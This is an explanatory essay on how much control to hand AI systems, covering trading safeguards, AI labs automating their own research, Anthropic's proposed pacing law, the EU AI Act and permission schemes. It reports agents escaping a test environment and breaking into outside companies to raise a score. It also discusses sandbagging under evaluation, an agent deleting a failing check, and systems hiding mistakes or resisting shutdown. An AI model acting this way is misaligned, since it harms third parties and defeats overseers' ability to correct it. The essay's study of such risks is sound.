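Halting trading in some shares can disturb the prices of other investments. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Many of the pauses affected funds that hold many shares, and traders struggled to value a fund when some of its shares were not trading. Some funds fell much further than their holdings did.

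The prospect of a halt can also make people sell sooner. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes if its main index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. Because the two triggers were so close together, investors who feared being locked in had good reason to sell as soon as trading resumed. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. In March 2020 the US market reached its 7% trigger on four days but never reached the 20% trigger that would have closed it for the day. The wider gaps between triggers gave buyers more time to return, although the two crises also differed in other ways.

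A power grid can't pause the way a stock exchange can close for an afternoon, because disconnecting customers is the harm that operators are trying to limit, and some customers depend on medical equipment at home. A data centre also needs cooling while its computers run. In both places, switching off an AI controller is safe only if another controller takes over immediately, so engineers have to test the handover as thoroughly as they test the AI.

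### AI trading agents in 2026

Existing safeguards apply to an order no matter how a program produced it, and US regulators have so far relied on this. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, calls its rules technology-neutral, but it added a discussion of AI agents to its 2026 oversight report. FINRA warned that agents might act without a person's approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, or take so many steps that nobody could trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do, recording their actions and deciding where a person should be involved.

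A person could reasonably approve the trades of an agent that adjusts a pension fund once a day. For an agent that sends thousands of orders a minute, approval would be a formality, and the firm would have to rely on limits. But an agent could still manipulate prices with a series of orders that are each small enough to stay within those limits, so the firm also needs surveillance that looks for patterns across orders.

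In April 2025, the Bank of England warned that if many firms use similar models or data, their programs may buy and sell the same assets at the same time and deepen a fall in prices, as the programs did in 2010. The bank also suggested that a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely. It presented both as possibilities, not as events it had observed.

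In January 2026 a UK parliamentary committee criticised the country's financial authorities for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests designed around AI. Such tests would be useful only if they ran several firms' agents in the same simulated market, because testing one agent alone can't show how the others will respond to it. Grid planners already face a similar requirement under NERC's load-shedding standard, which makes them coordinate their designs if their areas could end up on the same isolated section of the grid.

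## AI research inside the laboratories

AI companies have far more freedom than brokers in deciding how much control to give their systems. When an AI company uses its own models to build the next ones, it develops the system, uses it, sets its operating limits and judges the results, usually without needing outside approval first. A broker's trading program can't raise its own trading limit, because a risk manager sets it, and a regulator can fine the firm if the limit is badly set.

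Mistakes in this field can outlast the system that made them. If Doctronic's software renews the wrong tablet, it affects one patient, but a flaw that an AI system introduces into the training of its successor could affect everyone who uses the successor, including the researchers who build the next model. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) warned that competition might drive companies to delegate most of their software research to agents, which could weaken human oversight.

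The industry uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for AI helping to build better AI. The term covers a range from a model that tidies up training data to one that builds its successor with no human involved. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

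### Four kinds of decision

AI now does most of the coding. Clark and Marina Favaro wrote in a June post, described by Fortune (2026), that Claude produced more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Engineers who ship that much code can't read each line as carefully as before without spending far more of the day reviewing code.

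Researchers still choose the experiments, but with a lot of help from AI. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), AI systems at Google DeepMind help researchers design models, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Bad choices of experiment are harder to catch than bad code, because a bug usually makes something fail, but nobody sees the results of an experiment that the AI didn't suggest.

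Running experiments is easier to delegate safely because a company can cap the computing power an agent may use, much as a broker caps a trading program's position. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that agents already control some of the computing resources for developing the next Gemini models, but does not give the share.

People still decide whether to train or release a model, under policies their own companies write. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, compared these policies and found that they commit developers to testing for dangerous abilities and set conditions for halting development. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company's framework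 has treated AI research as one of its main areas of severe risk, alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons.

Before releasing a model, a company can also use it for internal research. Rules that apply only at release would not cover this period, when the model may already be helping to develop its successor.

### Google's figures and its chief's remarks

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved. Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to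 more computing power and organisational investment.

The 88% counts human involvement and Anthropic's 80% counts authorship, so the two figures don't conflict. An engineer who tells an agent what to build and accepts the result has steered the change without writing any of it. The 88% doesn't measure prior review either, because someone can steer a change without checking the finished code. It also counts a spelling correction the same as a change to how the next model learns.

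A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November. Faisal reports that Kavukcuoglu also promised to keep humans overseeing the process.

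Both accounts could be true. Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to produce a better model, and experiments, training runs and analysis take the rest. If AI makes coding five times faster, the project still takes 76% as long, and even instant coding would only reduce that to 70%. Researchers would notice a large change in their working day, while the company's progress would speed up much less. Kavukcuoglu was also speaking after three further releases, and a quick run of releases is a poor measure of how fast capability is rising.

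But the two statements also had different audiences. Slow self-improvement reassures people reading a safety report, but customers and investors are more impressed when it is fast. Google holds the index and the coding records, so outsiders can't easily tell which account is closer to the truth.

### How users supervise Anthropic's agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, a study Anthropic published in February 2026, examines how people oversee its programming agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act with automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's instructions), compared with 5% for newer users.

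This suggests that people move from approving each step to watching the agent and interrupting it when needed. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, but once approval is turned off, interrupting is the only way to stop a mistake. Experienced users may also give the agent harder jobs, which go wrong more often. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

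Anthropic's own staff also changed their habits between August and December 2025. Their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions would fall if the agent improved, but also if engineers stopped checking its work closely.

Usage data can't separate these explanations. Logs show when someone interrupted the agent, but not whether they were right to, which mistakes both the user and the agent missed, or whether someone reviewed the work later in another program. People who disliked the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so some of the difference may come from who kept using it rather than what they learned. When customers build their own agents on Anthropic's models, the company sees individual requests instead of whole sessions. It had Claude judge from these requests whether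 a person was involved, and Claude judged that one was for 73% of the agents' actions.

Most of these users were not building frontier models, which are among the most capable in the world. A programmer can see that a web page is broken, but a subtle flaw in training data may not show until the next model is finished. The approval figures also predate Anthropic's switch to automated checks in August.

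### The employees' letter

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had left a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to pause or resume training, so it could stop quickly but was also free to start again.

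A week later, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signers later rose to 1,324, as the programmer Willison noted on his blog. The signers asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let countries "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a stop or a pause, and the letter's supporters argued that no single company or country could slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

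Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People this senior could slow their own companies down. But each company might prefer that they all slow down, yet still gain by continuing whatever the others do. A binding agreement solves this only if each company can check that the others are complying, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check how a rival uses its models internally.

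Signing the letter committed the companies to very little. OpenAI endorsed it, but its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future".

### Amodei's proposed law

In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow its capability gains. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives the growing use of AI to build AI as one reason. In early November, an outside group found that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before, according to ABC News (*Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, 2026).

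At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law with five elements. According to a newsletter summary, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- Companies would assess a new frontier model's risks each time they began training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
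- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, and check that its safety practices operate as described.
- A model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future frontier models during a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially.
- Models that reached certain capability thresholds could not go into training or use without matching gains in safety and security.

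The government could also block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, following a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This would take the final decision on the riskiest models away from the developer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power but expects disputes over how officials use it, because the science of risk assessment is still weak. An official might have to stop a training run worth billions of dollars based on evidence that experts interpret in opposite ways.

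According to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the plan would let states pass stricter rules in most areas, and following the law would not protect a company from lawsuits. That makes the plan tougher on developers than the Cicero Institute's bill for clinical AI, which would cap some damages.

The evaluators address a weakness that Amodei had already admitted. Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but he wrote in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators of this kind. They would add more protection if a public body appointed them, since a company can end a voluntary arrangement.

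Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the wait, during which the new model may still do safety and security work. It postponed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. Parekh reports that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic itself decides which of its models advance the frontier and so trigger the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) adds that the 14-day wait could get longer over time.

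### How much delay a wait would cause

Research continues during the wait because the company can keep using its previous model. If each new model makes research 50% faster than the last, the old model does in 60 days what the new one would have done in 40, so a 60-day wait delays research by 20 days. Over six generations, the delays add up to 120 days, a third of the total time spent waiting.

More detailed modelling gives results of a similar size. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how long the waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress and favours a much longer slowdown.

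| Estimated delay to | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI that fully automates AI research (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| AI that automates nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

All three rows depend on the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high. But even the longest of these delays is well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped in September to gain from pacing. Lifland estimates that postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

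Critics who want AI development to stop completely find Dario Amodei's figures for how much Anthropic would slow down absurd. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car near the Grand Canyon in thick fog, where driving slightly slower does not solve the problem. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because it could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay AI's benefits.

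AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a much longer lag, in which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training perhaps nine months earlier. That rule would avoid arguments over which models are "significantly" better, but auditors would still have to determine which uses count as AI research. For example, if a new model fixes a bug in software that both safety and capability teams use, it helps both.

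### Regulatory capture and rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry or its largest firms bend regulation to their advantage. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge against the November plan, according to Axios's December article *AI leaders beg*. The Patriot Post asks who stands to benefit most from the rules in *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026), and Terry (2026) describes an unfriendly reception outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. In September, Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

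The charge is more plausible for some parts of the plan than others. Testing and embedded evaluators have large fixed costs, which a rich company can absorb more easily than a challenger just reaching the frontier. Small companies far behind would be exempt. The effect of the waiting period depends on how "significantly greater capabilities" is defined. If it means greater than the company's own previous model, every company near the frontier waits. If it means greater than any model already in use, only the leader waits and its rivals can catch up, so a leader would have little reason to write that rule for its own benefit. Congress could also define the term without relying on Anthropic's wording. Parekh notes in a second article that Democrats take control of both houses in January.

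The objection that rivals won't wait is stronger. When Anthropic raised the idea of a slowdown in June, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that it was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but his praise didn't commit him to anything. A federal law would deal with this problem inside the United States, because Musk's company would have to wait too.

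It would not bind Chinese companies. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If China kept its present pace, a delay of 126 days would use up between a third and two thirds of that lead. Amodei would protect the lead with tighter controls on chip exports while seeking cooperation with China on safety. Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than any American lead could cover, so an international agreement is probably necessary. That dispute has to be settled to justify repeatedly lengthening a 60-day wait, but not to justify the wait itself.

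### What a company could learn while it waits

A waiting period is worth more if the company uses it to gather evidence. Suppose 20 outside evaluators each check ten substantial code changes by the new model every working day. They could check about 2,000 changes in 14 days and about 8,600 in 60 days. If they found no serious flaw, the rule of three would rule out a serious-flaw rate above 0.15% after 14 days and above 0.035% after 60. If the model then made 100,000 such changes in a year, the 14-day result would be compatible with up to 150 serious flaws and the 60-day result with up to 35.

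The changes would have to come from realistic work. Safety and security tasks are one source, since Anthropic's version of the wait allows them. Evaluators could also give the new model and its predecessor the same completed research projects, with the results removed, and compare which experiments each chose. This would test the model's judgement about what to try, which counting bugs doesn't measure. They could plant errors to test the engineers who review the model's work.

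These tests assume that the model behaves the same way in ordinary use as it does during testing. Google's report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance, so the company already treats this assumption as something to check. Some harm would also appear too late, because a flaw that the new model introduces into its successor can't show up until the successor exists, long after 60 days have passed. Companies would therefore need to record what each model contributed so they could trace the flaw and retrain without it.

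The outline sets the length of the wait but doesn't require the model to achieve any particular result before it ends. Anthropic has published principles for widening its models' authority as trust in them grows, but waiting alone doesn't show that a model can be trusted. An agency could set the required results before training finishes and extend the wait if the model falls short. It could also let the model take on the work in stages, starting with code that engineers review and ending with the choice of experiments. The company could fall back on the previous model at any stage, since it would have been using that model for its research until the wait ended.

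## Rules meant for every field at once

Amodei's waiting period would bind only the few companies at the frontier of AI. Other rules are meant to cover a hospital, a welfare office and a software company alike. The broadest in force is the European Union's AI Act, which dates from August 2024. It sorts AI systems by use and sets duties for the riskier uses, but it contains no scale of how much a system may do without a person's approval.

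### How the AI Act sorts uses

The EU's AI Act bans some practices and places heavy duties on "high-risk" uses. For others it requires only openness (a chatbot's users must know they are talking to a machine), and it sets no rules for the rest. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine bans, including one on social scoring. The newest, on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026.

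A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or because its use appears in a list called Annex III. The list names specific uses in eight areas, from policing to education. The essential services section, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes AI that grants or reclaims public benefits, scores people's credit, or prices life and health insurance, but not AI that prices motor insurance.

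| Use | Treatment under the Act | Start of high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on benefits, helping judges or arbitrators, safety components of the power supply | In Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices that need outside certification | High-risk as products | 2 August 2028 |
| Cars, aircraft and, since 2026, machinery | Mostly left to each sector's own rules | Set by those rules |
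| Share trading, AI companies' internal research | Not on the high-risk list | None |
| Military weapons | Outside the Act | None |

The Act might not have covered Robodebt at all. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output, whereas Robodebt's averaging followed a fixed rule. The entry on reclaiming benefits looks made for such a scheme, but while it would cover a learned model that produced false debts, it probably would not cover the simple arithmetic that produced Robodebt's. Data protection law would still have applied in Europe.

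### What Article 14 requires

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves oddly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, but the doctors in Pakistan who were trained in AI knew about this bias and still followed wrong advice.

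Oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", but the article doesn't define any levels. A welfare agency could have an official sign each refusal, or let the software send refusals and have officials read a sample afterwards. Either might comply if the officials had the right tools and enough authority. Utah's draft law is much stricter on this point because it specifies what counts as review.

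Article 14 does set a firm limit for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. People may need the check most in those fields, because a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry.

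The Act also distinguishes roughly between helping with a decision and shaping it. A system used for a purpose in Annex III is exempt from the high-risk duties if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the outcome, unless it profiles people. The Act does not similarly distinguish between shaping a decision and making it alone, although most of the disputes in medicine, law and insurance are about that difference.

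### Changing the list

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can add a use to Annex III without new legislation if the use falls within one of the eight areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* reproduces the eleven criteria the Commission must weigh. They include how far the system acts autonomously, whether a person can override it, whether people can realistically opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights can't count as easily reversible. The Commission can remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, provided overall protection does not fall.

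The Commission can't add a ninth area, so only the EU's legislators could add share trading. The Commission has until August 2028 to review the areas themselves.

The European Commission's first review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), proposed no change to Annex III. Officials consulted governments, read 547 responses from companies and the public, and sorted 3,791 incidents reported between January 2024 and May 2025. They looked more closely at the roughly 380 incidents that fell within the eight areas. The Commission decided to monitor several uses that the list does not clearly cover, including therapy chatbots, tenant screening and debt collection. One government had suggested adding AI that decides on gun licences and permits for explosives, but the Commission found "scant evidence" for that.

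It is reasonable to require evidence of harm, but the incidents came mostly from news coverage, and journalists will notice a fake video of a politician long before they notice a thousand people wrongly refused a flat. The Commission acknowledged that its incident data were incomplete, and most governments thought it was too early to change a list whose duties had not yet taken effect.

### The 2026 delay

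Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone, because an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed those duties shortly before they were due to start in August 2026. It did so partly because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline it has since updated.

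The delay also has a lasting effect, because systems already on the market when the duties begin are generally exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Companies have sixteen more months to sell systems that will be exempt, though those meant for public authorities must eventually comply.

The amendments also narrow the definition of a safety component. Software that its maker intends only to optimise performance, automate a task or assist the user has no "safety function", so part of the classification now depends on how a company describes its own product. According to the commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, machinery now falls under its own sector's rules, which must incorporate the AI Act's high-risk requirements. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes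 "more cosmetic than real". Supporters of strict oversight could be just as unhappy, because the EU has postponed the protection without making it more precise.

### Permissions that depend on stakes and performance

Researchers have designed general schemes for setting how much an AI system may do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, bases an agent's permissions on the stakes of each task and on how well the agent keeps performing.

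Suppose a hospital uses an agent to manage its supplies. Reordering gloves is cheap and easy to reverse, so the agent has standing permission to do it as long as its safety certificate is valid and its reputation score stays high enough. Changing the oxygen system's settings is neither cheap nor easy to reverse, so the agent gets access for that one job only, perhaps after a person approves. A new agent starts with spending caps and compulsory oversight, which loosen as its record improves. If its score drops suddenly or a monitor flags strange behaviour, it loses its permissions at once, and so does any agent it has passed them to.

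The scheme also restricts what people should delegate. If nobody can check the result of a task, people should split the task into smaller parts until somebody can check each one. The software may give a failed step to another agent if the step is reversible, but if it is irreversible and critical, the work must stop or go to a person.

Automatic withdrawal improves on arrangements like Doctronic's first agreement, which had none. But the scheme relies heavily on the score. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could earn a high score by accepting only easy jobs, and a perfect record with gloves doesn't show that an agent can handle oxygen. Withdrawal could also cause harm, because hospitals whose agents share a model would all need extra staff at once if its score collapsed.

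The scheme is still an untested proposal. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026), by Cheng, Cheng and Siu, proposes another untested scheme, which moves agents through four stages of autonomy as they prove reliable.

### A threshold that rises with severity

A second design judges each action separately. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), Armesto and Kolb point out that an agent can find the right answer and still have no authority to act on it. They would let an agent take an action alone only if

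P(σ ∧ ε ∧ π ∧ ι | h, K) ≥ α(R).

The left side is the probability that the agent is doing the task the person meant (σ), relying on permitted and current evidence (ε), using an approved method (π), and acting within its authority (ι). The agent estimates this probability from the history of the task so far (h) and the written rules it works under (K). R is the severity of the action, and the threshold α never falls as R rises.

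One example is a request to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. Company rules let an AI agent act alone on a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It may hold a seat, but it needs approval to buy the ticket.

Armesto and Kolb give no values for the threshold, but the cost rule for dropping prior review suggests one. If asking a person costs $10 and an unauthorised action costs R dollars, acting alone is cheaper on average when (1 − P) × R is less than $10, so the threshold for P is 1 − 10/R. If a wrongly held seat costs $50 and a wrongly bought ticket costs $1,000, P must exceed 80% for the agent to hold the seat without asking and 99% for it to buy the ticket.

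Say the agent is 98% sure it has the right trip and meeting time, 97% sure its fares and policy document are current, and 99% sure of each of the other two conditions. If the four are independent, the combined probability is about 93%, so the agent may hold the seat but not buy the ticket. It could ask the employee to confirm the meeting time and fetch the fares again. Even if that made the agent certain of the first two conditions, the combined probability would reach only 98%, and it would still have to ask before buying.

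The formula is only as reliable as the estimates in it. An overconfident agent will authorise itself too often, so somebody has to check how often the actions it rated 99% safe really were authorised. That check becomes impractical at high stakes. An action that could do $1 million of damage would need a probability of 99.999%, and by the rule of three, supporting that figure would take 300,000 authorised actions in a row.

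An action can also be authorised without being justified. An agent that took Robodebt's policy as its rules could have sent every notice. Armesto and Kolb accept this limit and claim only that their design would make the rules easier to inspect.

### A delegate with nothing to lose

Both designs treat an agent somewhat like a new employee whose authority grows with experience. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that an AI system lacks an important restraint that an employee has. Employees know they could lose their job, reputation or freedom if they abuse their authority, and this influences what they decide to do. An AI system has no career to protect, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off after a failure, the people and organisations around it bear the consequences.

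DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of an agent whose job is to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a tolerance or deleting the check that revealed the problem. A scientist who did that knowingly would risk their career, but an agent might do it just because its instructions reward finishing.

One objection is that nobody holds an autopilot accountable either, and that suing or fining the company is enough. DeBardeleben partly agrees, but answers that liability affects the agent only through precautions the company takes beforehand. Another objection is that future systems might come to care about their own survival or reputation. That could make things worse, because a system afraid of losing its authority would have a reason to hide its mistakes or resist shutdown. DeBardeleben's remedy is never to let the process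 that proposes an action be the only one that approves and audits it.

The argument has merit, but it overstates how much personal stakes make people careful. Cigna's doctors had licences to lose and still barely looked at the claims they refused. Fear of consequences can also distort judgement, as it may when radiologists worry about lawsuits. An AI system's lack of personal stakes is a good reason to require independent checks on it, but not to assume that a person in its place would have been careful.

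### Power that nobody can take back

In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic sets out a general approach to giving AI systems control. It expects to let them do more on their own as trust in their values and behaviour grows. It sees giving them high-stakes power that people can't revoke as a much bigger step, which calls for extreme caution and which it would prefer to avoid for now.

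The principle separates mistakes that people can correct from those they can't. But an AI system's authority can become irrevocable without anyone deciding that it should. A tax office might keep the legal right to switch off its AI system long after the staff who could do the work have left. An organisation applying the principle would have to check who has the right to switch the system off and regularly test whether it could still manage without it.

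Some acts are so severe that many people would never delegate them to an AI system, however good its record. Launching nuclear weapons is the clearest case. In 2022 the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control that decision.

The case for this ban is that nobody can run the trials that would justify trusting a machine with the decision, and one error could kill millions. That holds even if people are no more reliable than machines. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more and reported a false alarm. He was right, and the time he took to think also helped guard against a mistaken response.

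In 2019, however, the strategists Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider an automated nuclear response, because newer missiles might leave a president too little time to decide. An enemy might be more tempted to strike if it believed it could destroy the country's leaders before they gave an order. But an automated response would turn a false alarm into a war, and governments have other ways to survive a first strike, such as submarines that can retaliate later.

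A ban on delegating the launch decision also covers only the last step. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning would have even less chance of spotting a mistake than the doctors who received planted errors. A stricter rule would require evidence from a separate source, such as radar that doesn't feed into the same software.

### The dispute over lethal force

Governments disagree much more about weapons that choose and attack targets without a person approving each strike. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and for limits on the rest. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Russia voting against. US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can mean judgment about when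 and where to deploy a weapon rather than about each target.

Supporters of autonomous weapons have some strong arguments. Warships already carry guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, because a sailor would be too slow. If jamming cuts a drone's radio link, the drone must either choose a target itself or fail. Software also doesn't fire out of fear or revenge. Opponents reply that software may mistake a farmer for a soldier, that nobody may be held responsible for the death, and that a machine should never decide to kill a person.

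Better software could resolve the first of these objections, and clearer rules on command responsibility might resolve the second. Neither would affect the third, so supporters and opponents can agree about every test result and still disagree about the weapon. The third objection applies much less to missile defences, which usually target other machines. A ban on targeting people is therefore easier to defend than a ban on all autonomous weapons.

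AI companies have also become part of the dispute. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that the models weren't yet reliable enough. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's objection would weaken as the models became more reliable.

### Whether safe steps add up safely

Armesto and Kolb note that a company may permit two actions separately but forbid them together. An employee might be allowed to draft payments and approve them, but not to approve a payment they drafted. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They think each transfer of work to AI could be sensible by itself, while all the transfers together could leave people with little influence over their future.

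Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but companies also need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People who are needed can strike, resign or refuse. If AI does most of the work, that leverage shrinks. A government that collects most of its revenue from a few AI companies might come to resemble an oil state that can ignore its citizens.

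Losses in one area would then make it harder to resist losses elsewhere. Companies with more money and fewer workers could lobby for rules that suit them, and AI-made media could shape what voters want. Competition would push firms and countries to give AI more control, since any that kept people in charge might fall behind. None of this would require an AI system to rebel or even make a mistake, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

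In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a different future. They distinguish how quickly AI improves from how quickly organisations change to use it. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, especially in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Meanwhile, they expect more people to work on directing and checking AI, and companies that control it badly to lose customers or face regulators.

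The two accounts make different predictions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the share of national income that goes to wages should fall for a long time, organisations should drop human checks to keep up with rivals, and governments should find it harder to reverse a transfer of control to AI even when voters want to. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, adoption of AI should lag far behind what it can do, jobs in oversight should grow, and institutions should take authority back after failures.

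So far, the regulated fields mostly fit the second account. Doctronic and the AI arbitrator both started slowly, and California took Cruise's cars off the road within weeks of a crash. AI research fits it badly, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code and the company's engineers step in less often than before. Slow adoption in hospitals offers limited reassurance if the companies that build their software have already delegated most of their own work to AI.

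Slow adoption also only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues. It gives institutions time to notice a loss of influence, but they have to be looking for one. Suppose ten hospitals each hand a task to AI, and each plans to hire temporary doctors if the system fails. An inspector who visits one hospital at a time will approve every plan, unable to see that all ten rely on the same fifty doctors. If the hospitals use the same software and it fails everywhere at once, most of the plans won't work.

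Nobody currently has the job of monitoring the total control given to AI systems across fields. Utah's AI office sees the pilots it approves. The European Commission reviews its list every year, but it decides whether to add a use by looking at that use alone, and the criterion closest to a measure of the total is how widely people use the system. Audit offices can spot a transfer of authority that a government has not acknowledged, as the GAO did with Medicare, but they usually examine one programme at a time. The UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025, could compare countries, but it has no power to demand data.

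National statistics offices may be best placed to collect this information, because they already survey employers in every industry and can often compel answers. They could ask which decisions software makes without a person's approval, how many staff could take over those decisions within a week, and when the organisation last tested this. The answers would show whether human fallbacks were disappearing in many fields at once. They would reveal less about AI companies, because a few firms account for most of the delegation that matters there and confidentiality rules usually prevent offices from publishing figures that identify a single firm.
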